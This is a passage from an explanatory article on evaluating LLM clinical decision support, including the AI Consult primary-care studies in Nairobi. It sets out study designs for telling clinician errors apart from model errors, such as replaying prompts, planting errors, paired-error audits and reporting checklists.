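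These reductions may partly reflect better note-writing. The reviewers judged care from the notes, and the tool encourages officers to write fuller ones, which can make the same diagnosis look better supported. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where it is hardest to tell whether the officer failed to ask a question or just didn't record the answer. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

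Still, the model seems to catch errors after reading them. In one example from the paper, a red alert led an officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from the treatment plan. This is surprising because GPT-4o lost more accuracy than any other model when Lopez and colleagues gave it misleading context in the laboratory.

One possible explanation is that AI Consult has a different task. Lopez and colleagues asked for a differential diagnosis and a plan, so the model could use the clinician's items in its answer. In AI Consult, the model's task is to find fault with the officer's work, and its prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of mistakes that deserve a red alert. Everett and colleagues cite work from 1983, long before LLMs, on programs that critiqued a physician's plan instead of producing their own.

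The tool's timing may also help. It runs after each section, so it reviews the history before the officer has entered a diagnosis. It can then flag missing facts, and Penda made missing vital signs a reason for a red alert. A similar tool in the emergency department could prompt the clinician for the second arm's blood pressure before anyone enters "heart attack" in the record. But Penda had to limit such prompts, because in early tests the tool raised so many red alerts about incomplete histories that officers could not realistically have acted on them all.

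The mistakes in Nairobi were also probably easier to recognise than those in the journal cases, because many of them broke a known guideline. Korom and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations. Testing them would require running the same model on the same visits with the officer's diagnosis hidden.

### Whether clinicians act on the review

An alert helps only if someone responds to it. To measure this, Penda tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last review of at least one section was still red. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among officers who saw the alerts than among those whose alerts were hidden. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found most were sound. They then began coaching officers and showing each one how they compared with their colleagues, and the share fell substantially.

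Among officers who could see the alerts, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were improving their practice. The officers may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red alert.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later trial in the same network that tested whether patients did better. From April to July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results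 differ in direction, probably because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics.

The trial therefore didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failure. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even when their care is imperfect, which makes an improvement hard to detect. But experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the notes more highly when officers had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

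Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered the officer's decision justified in only 284. So the red alerts were usually warranted, and officers relied too little on the advice much more often than the advice was bad. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool.

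Habits may be especially hard to change. Among patients with a fever, officers with the tool used antibiotics correctly about as often as officers without it (42% and 46%, a difference that could be due to chance). This group was small, with 315 patients, but Agweyu and colleagues suggest that prescribing antibiotics for fever is deeply ingrained.

The review of red alerts can't show how many mistakes got a green tick. An officer's wrong diagnosis could lead the model to return one, and nobody would then have a reason to look at the visit again. Penda added the tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, so they may well treat the tick as permission to continue. If a tool like this gave a green tick to "heart attack, start blood thinners", the clinician would have less reason to check the arm pressures than with no tool.

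## Study designs that separate human from model error

Suppose the clinician gives the man with the torn aorta a blood thinner, and he dies. The hospital investigates and finds that the clinician's prompt read "58-year-old man, sudden chest pain, probable heart attack". The model had ranked heart attack first and listed the drug among the next steps. The clinician and the model were both wrong, and the investigators want to know whether one error caused the other.

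### When the clinician's input caused the error

A clinician's input caused a model's error if the model would have been right about the same case without that input. Investigators can't test this counterfactual with a human consultant, who can't forget the clinician's opinion and start again. With a model, they can open a new conversation and enter the full case, including the blood pressures in both arms, while leaving out the suspected diagnosis. If the model now ranks aortic dissection first, the clinician's input caused its error. If it ranks heart attack first again, it would have made the mistake anyway.

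Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, investigators can usually estimate only the probability that the clinician's input caused an error. Suppose the model misses dissection in 2 of 20 runs (10%) on the full case and in 11 of 20 runs (55%) with the clinician's prompt. Even if the model would have missed dissection in 10% of runs either way, the other 45 percentage points are due to the input. They make up at least 82% of the errors with the clinician's prompt (45 ÷ 55). The investigators still can't be certain what caused an error in the one reply that the clinician received.

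Likewise, a clinician's error is due to the model's advice if the clinician would have been right without it. This is harder to check, because a clinician can't forget the advice after reading it. Researchers need either an unaided answer from the same clinician or answers from a similar group of clinicians who never saw the advice.

### Why comparing doctors with and without AI is not enough

Most trials compare doctors who have a model with doctors who don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that unaided doctors are right in 62% of cases and doctors with the model in 70%. The model helped, but this result fits several explanations:

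- The model is right in 70% of cases, and the doctors adopt whatever it recommends.
- The model would be right in 80% of cases if it had all the facts, but the doctors' prompts mislead it.
- The model is right in 80% of cases whatever the doctors type, but they reject some of its correct advice.

A hospital would need a better model in the first situation, better prompts in the second and more receptive doctors in the third. If the model scored 80% when tested alone on the full cases, that would rule out the first explanation, but it would not show whether the problem was the prompts or the doctors' response to the advice. For this reason, Goh and colleagues' trial could not show why physicians with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone.

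### Measuring the loss at each step

Researchers can locate the loss by running the model on three versions of each case. The first contains all the facts, the second contains only the clinician's summary with any opinion deleted, and the third adds the clinician's hypothesis to that summary. The table continues the invented example with 100 cases.

| Answer | Right | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
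| Model, full case | 80 | |
| Model, clinician's summary | 74 | −6 (omission) |
| Model, summary and hypothesis | 67 | −7 (steering) |
| Joint answer | 70 | +3 (the clinician's rescue) |

The model gave six fewer correct answers because of the clinician's omissions, and another seven fewer because of the clinician's hypothesis. The clinician's final answers were right in three more cases than the model's advice. This brought the clinician to 70 correct cases, compared with 62 unaided. Adopting the answers of a model that had the full case would have raised the total to 80.

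The result depends on what counts as the full case. It should contain only facts that the clinician had or could have obtained by the time they typed in the case. If it includes a scan from the following day, researchers will overestimate the loss from omission, because the clinician couldn't have entered that result. If researchers take the full case from the patient's record, they may underestimate the loss, because the record also lacks anything nobody checked, such as the blood pressure in the second arm. Written cases avoid both problems, since the researchers decide what the clinician could have known.

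Deleting the clinician's opinion from a summary also takes judgement. "Left arm pressure low, cuff probably loose" contains a finding and a reason to ignore it. If the editor leaves in "cuff probably loose", any error that phrase causes will be counted as an error of omission, although nothing was missing from the summary. Two people could edit the summaries separately and report how often they disagreed.

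### Gains and losses that cancel out

Two very different clinicians could produce a net rescue of three cases. One corrects three of the model's wrong answers and accepts all its right ones, which raises the number of correct answers from 67 to 70. The other corrects 15 wrong answers but rejects 12 right ones, and reaches the same total.

The net effect of steering can also hide gains and losses. A net loss of seven correct answers might mean that the clinician's hypothesis led the model to change 11 correct answers to wrong ones and four wrong answers to correct ones. A hospital that hid every hypothesis from the model would then lose those four corrections.

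In the trial by Everett and colleagues, after reading the model's second opinion, physicians gained a total of 102 points on the final diagnosis and next steps and lost 13. The average gain, about 15% of the available points, doesn't show those losses. Studies can avoid this problem by counting how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

### Why the order of the steps matters

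The figures of six for omission and seven for steering came from removing facts first and adding the hypothesis second. Researchers could also add the hypothesis to the full case. Suppose the model then scores 77:

| | No hypothesis | With the clinician's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | 80 | 77 |
| Clinician's summary | 74 | 67 |

Steering now lowers the score by three points (80 to 77) and omission lowers it by ten (77 to 67). The total drop is still 13 points, but most of it is now attributed to omission instead of steering. This can happen because each problem makes the other worse. A model that lacks the arm pressures has much less basis for rejecting "probable heart attack".

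One solution is to average the two orders, which attributes eight points to omission and five to steering. But a hospital would learn more from the four individual scores. Hiding the hypothesis but keeping the clinician's summary would raise the model's score by seven points. Supplying the missing facts but leaving the hypothesis in would raise it by ten, and making both changes would raise it by 13.

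### Separating the two kinds of anchoring

Clinicians and models can anchor on each other's views, and Everett and colleagues varied the opportunity for both kinds of anchoring at once. In the clinician-first group, the physician had committed to a diagnosis and the model had read it before the model gave its advice. In the model-first group, neither had happened by that point. The small difference in scores between the groups therefore can't show how much either change mattered.

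The groups differed in other ways too. Clinician-first physicians had already used conventional resources, and they immediately saw the table comparing the two opinions, which was optional for the model-first group.

To separate the two kinds of anchoring, researchers need all four combinations. The scores here are invented:

| | Clinician commits first | Clinician does not commit first |
|---|---|---|
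| Model does not see the clinician's view | 74 | 73 |
| Model sees the clinician's view | 69 | 64 |

Hiding the clinician's view raises the score by five points when the clinician commits first and by nine when they don't, an average of seven. Committing first raises the score by one point when the view is hidden and by five when it is shown, an average of three.

Everett and colleagues' trial corresponds to the top right and bottom left cells. These differ here by four points, which is the seven points gained by hiding the view minus the three gained by committing. A trial with only these two cells always measures the difference between the two average effects. The three-point difference that Everett and colleagues found could therefore mean that both effects are small, or that effects of ten and seven points nearly cancelled out.

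The bottom right cell is awkward to set up because the model has to see the view of a clinician who hasn't committed to one. Every clinician in the trial could type a one-line first impression. The software would then randomly decide whether to pass it to the model, and whether to require a full diagnosis and plan before the clinician reads the reply. Even one line is a small commitment, so this design would probably underestimate the effect of committing. But it would resemble ordinary use, in which clinicians mention a suspicion while asking a question.

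The design also needs many answers, because testing whether hiding the view matters more for clinicians who haven't committed requires comparing two differences (nine and five points here). With four equal groups, detecting the gap between them takes about four times as many answers as detecting an average effect of the same size.

### Planting errors

Researchers can also plant an error so that they know its source. Lopez and colleagues planted errors in the clinician's input and measured the model's answers, while Qazi and colleagues planted them in the model's advice and measured the physicians' answers. If nothing else differs between the groups with and without the planted error, that error must have caused any difference in accuracy beyond chance.

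Planting errors shows how much harm an error does when it occurs, but not how often errors occur. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in three of six cases, and each seems to have lowered physicians' scores on that case by about 28 points. If a model were wrong in one case out of 20, the same susceptibility would lower the average score by 1.4 points instead of 14.

Even that adjustment may be wrong, because the error rate can change how carefully physicians check the advice. A physician who spots a mistake in the second of six cases may check the remaining four carefully, while one who has seen 19 good recommendations in a row may not check the twentieth. Wrong advice could therefore do more harm per case in practice than in the trial. Researchers could test this by giving some physicians rare errors and others frequent ones. But at six cases an hour, a physician in the rare-error group would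 need more than three hours to complete 20 cases containing a single error.

*Trust or Verify?*, a trial protocol by Qazi and colleagues, doesn't list physicians' unaided answers among its outcomes. Without those answers, researchers can't tell which planted errors confirmed what a physician already thought.

A trial could test what happens when the advice repeats the clinician's own mistake. Each clinician would first write down a diagnosis without seeing any advice. If it was wrong, the software would randomly show the correct diagnosis, the clinician's own wrong diagnosis or a different wrong diagnosis, each with equally convincing reasons. If clinicians kept their original diagnosis more often when the software repeated it than when it showed a different wrong one, the repetition would have reinforced their error. Researchers should do this only with written or simulated cases, and tell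 participants afterwards that some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

### Replaying real conversations

Planted errors may not resemble the ones clinicians make. To study real errors, researchers can take logged conversations, remove the clinician's opinion from each prompt and rerun the model. Lopez and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-4o the cases from Everett and colleagues' trial with and without the physicians' original answers. Replaying logged conversations comes closest to the counterfactual definition because it changes only the clinician's opinion in a real prompt.

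Replaying a conversation works best for the first message, because the clinician's later messages respond to the model's earlier replies. If the model answers "dissection" in the replay, the clinician's next line, "And what dose should I give?", no longer makes sense. Researchers can stop at the first reply or have another LLM play the clinician, but simulated users have been a poor guide to real ones.

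Deleting the clinician's opinion from the prompt may not remove every sign of it. A prompt that no longer mentions a heart attack may still include the fact that the clinician ordered troponin and gave aspirin. The model can infer the suspicion from those actions, so replaying the case without the stated opinion would underestimate the clinician's influence.

Replay also requires the same model. Developers update and withdraw models, and a newer version might get the case right for reasons unrelated to the clinician's input. Investigators who have only the newer version can check for this by running the original prompt on it too, but they will then learn about that version rather than the one that advised the clinician. Replay also cannot show what the clinician would have done with a better reply.

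### Many runs, few cases

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology research, explains that an LLM's replies vary because it picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probability. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time whether or not it sees the clinician's opinion. If researchers run it once with the opinion and once without, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that it will be right without the opinion and wrong with it. They would then blame the clinician for a chance error.

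Repeating a model's runs gives a better estimate of how it handles each case but doesn't add cases. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 61 cases, or 1,220 times per condition, but those runs still cover only 61 cases. Similarly, one physician's answers to the six cases in a trial mostly reflect that physician's skill, since a strong physician tends to do well on all six and a weak one badly.

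Statisticians call such groups of related answers clusters. If each cluster contains *m* answers and *ρ* is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, then *n* answers carry about as much information as this number of unrelated ones:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

*Trust or Verify?* planned for 25 doctors in each group to answer six cases each, giving 150 answers per group. If the correlation between answers from the same doctor were 0.2, a figure chosen for illustration, those answers would carry as much information as 150 ÷ 2 = 75 independent answers. Treating them as 150 separate results would make the findings look more certain than they were. The protocol states "No clustering", which refers to the randomisation of individual doctors. The analysis still has to allow for the correlation between each doctor's six answers.

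Everett and colleagues' main analysis accounted for differences between physicians but not between sessions, although they randomised whole sessions of up to five people. This probably matters little, because the participants joined remotely and answered individually. The small number of cases matters more. Every physician worked on the same six, so recruiting more physicians would not provide evidence about other cases.

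Lopez and colleagues' statistical model allowed for some cases being harder than others, but it assumed that a clinician's input changes the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in every case. That assumption is doubtful because nearly all of the harm from real physicians' answers came from one case. Their significance tests may therefore understate the uncertainty about how a model would respond to clinicians' input on new cases.

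### Who decides what is right

All of these designs need someone to grade the answers. A grader who knows that an answer came from an AI may grade it more harshly or more generously, so Everett and colleagues hid the source from the two physicians who graded each answer. Graders may still recognize the source from the writing style. The two physicians' scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

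In a hospital study, graders should also decide on the correct diagnosis before they see the clinician's working diagnosis. Otherwise they may anchor on it too, and the study will count the clinician's error as the model's.

When there are too many answers for people to grade, researchers can use another LLM to grade them. Lopez and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to find diagnoses in the replies and match them with the clinician's. A clinician checked its work and found that at least 95% of the matches it reported were correct (its precision). The grading model's mistakes would partly cancel out if they were equally common with and without the clinician's input. They would bias the result if the grading model recognised a diagnosis more easily when the tested model had copied the clinician's wording.

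### An audit of paired errors

A hospital that is about to buy a model may not have time for a four-way trial. Amoei and colleagues propose a simpler check, which they call a paired-error audit. For each case, a clinician writes an unaided answer, and a fixed version of the model answers from the same information. Evaluators then score both against a standard chosen in advance. Their worked example has 1,000 cases:

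| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

In 80 cases (8.0%), only the clinician was wrong, and the model could help correct the error. In 60 (6.0%), only the model was wrong, and it could mislead a clinician who was right. In 15 (1.5%), both were wrong. Two models with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in how many errors they share with clinicians, because one may fail on the cases clinicians find hard and the other on different cases.

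The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), which is 2.1 times the expected rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence, a limit of about 0.86% here. The whole interval is above that limit, so this model would fail the test.

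If the interval includes the limit, the hospital has to review more cases or restrict the model's use. Passing is extremely difficult with 1,000 cases, even for a model whose errors are independent of the clinicians'. Such a model would produce about seven shared errors, but the whole interval is below the limit only if there are two or fewer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that it would pass only 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, it would pass only 60% of the time, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours.

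The limit may also be the wrong one. The model in the example fails, yet it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. A better model might be wrong in only 20 cases, ten of them shared with the clinician. That is more than five times the roughly two shared errors expected if their errors were independent. But this model is right in 85 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, and it makes only ten errors of its own. Amoei and colleagues would require a model to be accurate as well as independent, so this one would fail on independence. Hospitals would do better to look at all four counts, and at how serious the errors are, than to reject a model on this ratio. The proposal already includes a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

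The audit also doesn't show why an error was shared. If the "same information" is the clinician's own summary, a missing arm pressure could make the model wrong too, and the case would look like one that was hard for both. Running the model again on the full record would show whether the omission caused its error.

The audit also does not measure steering or automation bias, because the clinician and the model never see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat it with clinicians using the model, and again after any major update. By then, truly unaided answers may be harder to get, because daily use of a model may have changed how clinicians think about cases.

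Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has compared unaided clinicians with a fixed LLM on its own cases and published these four counts.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Other researchers can separate human from model error only if a study reports enough detail, most importantly the prompts, the full conversation logs, and the clinicians' unaided answers. Medical journals use checklists to encourage complete reporting, several of which cover AI.

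Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set out CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Under the checklist, researchers should report how they obtained and selected the input, whether people handled it and how the output contributed to decisions. One example of human input is an endoscopist choosing which video clips to give to an algorithm. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues warn that without a clear account of how people handled the input, it may be unclear whether a person or the AI made an error. Researchers should also report an analysis of errors or explain why they did not do one. The checklist, which experts agreed in January 2020, has no item for prompts, logs or unaided answers.

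DECIDE-AI, a checklist for small early studies in real care, comes closer (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). Its items cover how the input was entered, how often users agreed with the system and, where applicable, whether they changed their minds because of its advice. Researchers can report changes of mind properly only if they know what users thought beforehand, but the checklist does not require them to record this. It also covers significant errors by the AI, the software or the users, along with their apparent causes. It has no item for prompts or logs.

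TRIPOD-LLM is newer and specific to language models. The EQUATOR Network's *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* gives its scope as studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate an LLM, so it is the most likely of the three to make researchers describe their prompts. However, researchers could describe their own prompt without recording what each clinician typed. The stated scope concerns the model and does not mention clinicians' unaided answers.

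A checklist also has no effect if researchers ignore it. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine, found that the studies often left out details of prompting. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, found that 19 studies of AI for glaucoma reported only 30.3% of DECIDE-AI's AI-specific items. That result is a little unfair, since nine of the studies came out before the checklist did.

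Randomised trials are reported better. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials and found that the typical one met 90% of CONSORT-AI's requirements, although only ten reported using the guideline. The trials often omitted details such as the algorithm's version, and nobody can replay a conversation faithfully without knowing it.

Researchers can report more than these checklists require, but publishing everything can spoil later studies. Everett and colleagues keep their six cases private because a model trained on them might reproduce the answers, though they share the data on request. Logs from real care also contain patients' private information. Researchers could publish the standing instructions, the model's version and settings, and the counts of answers that changed, and give other teams controlled access to the cases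 and conversations.
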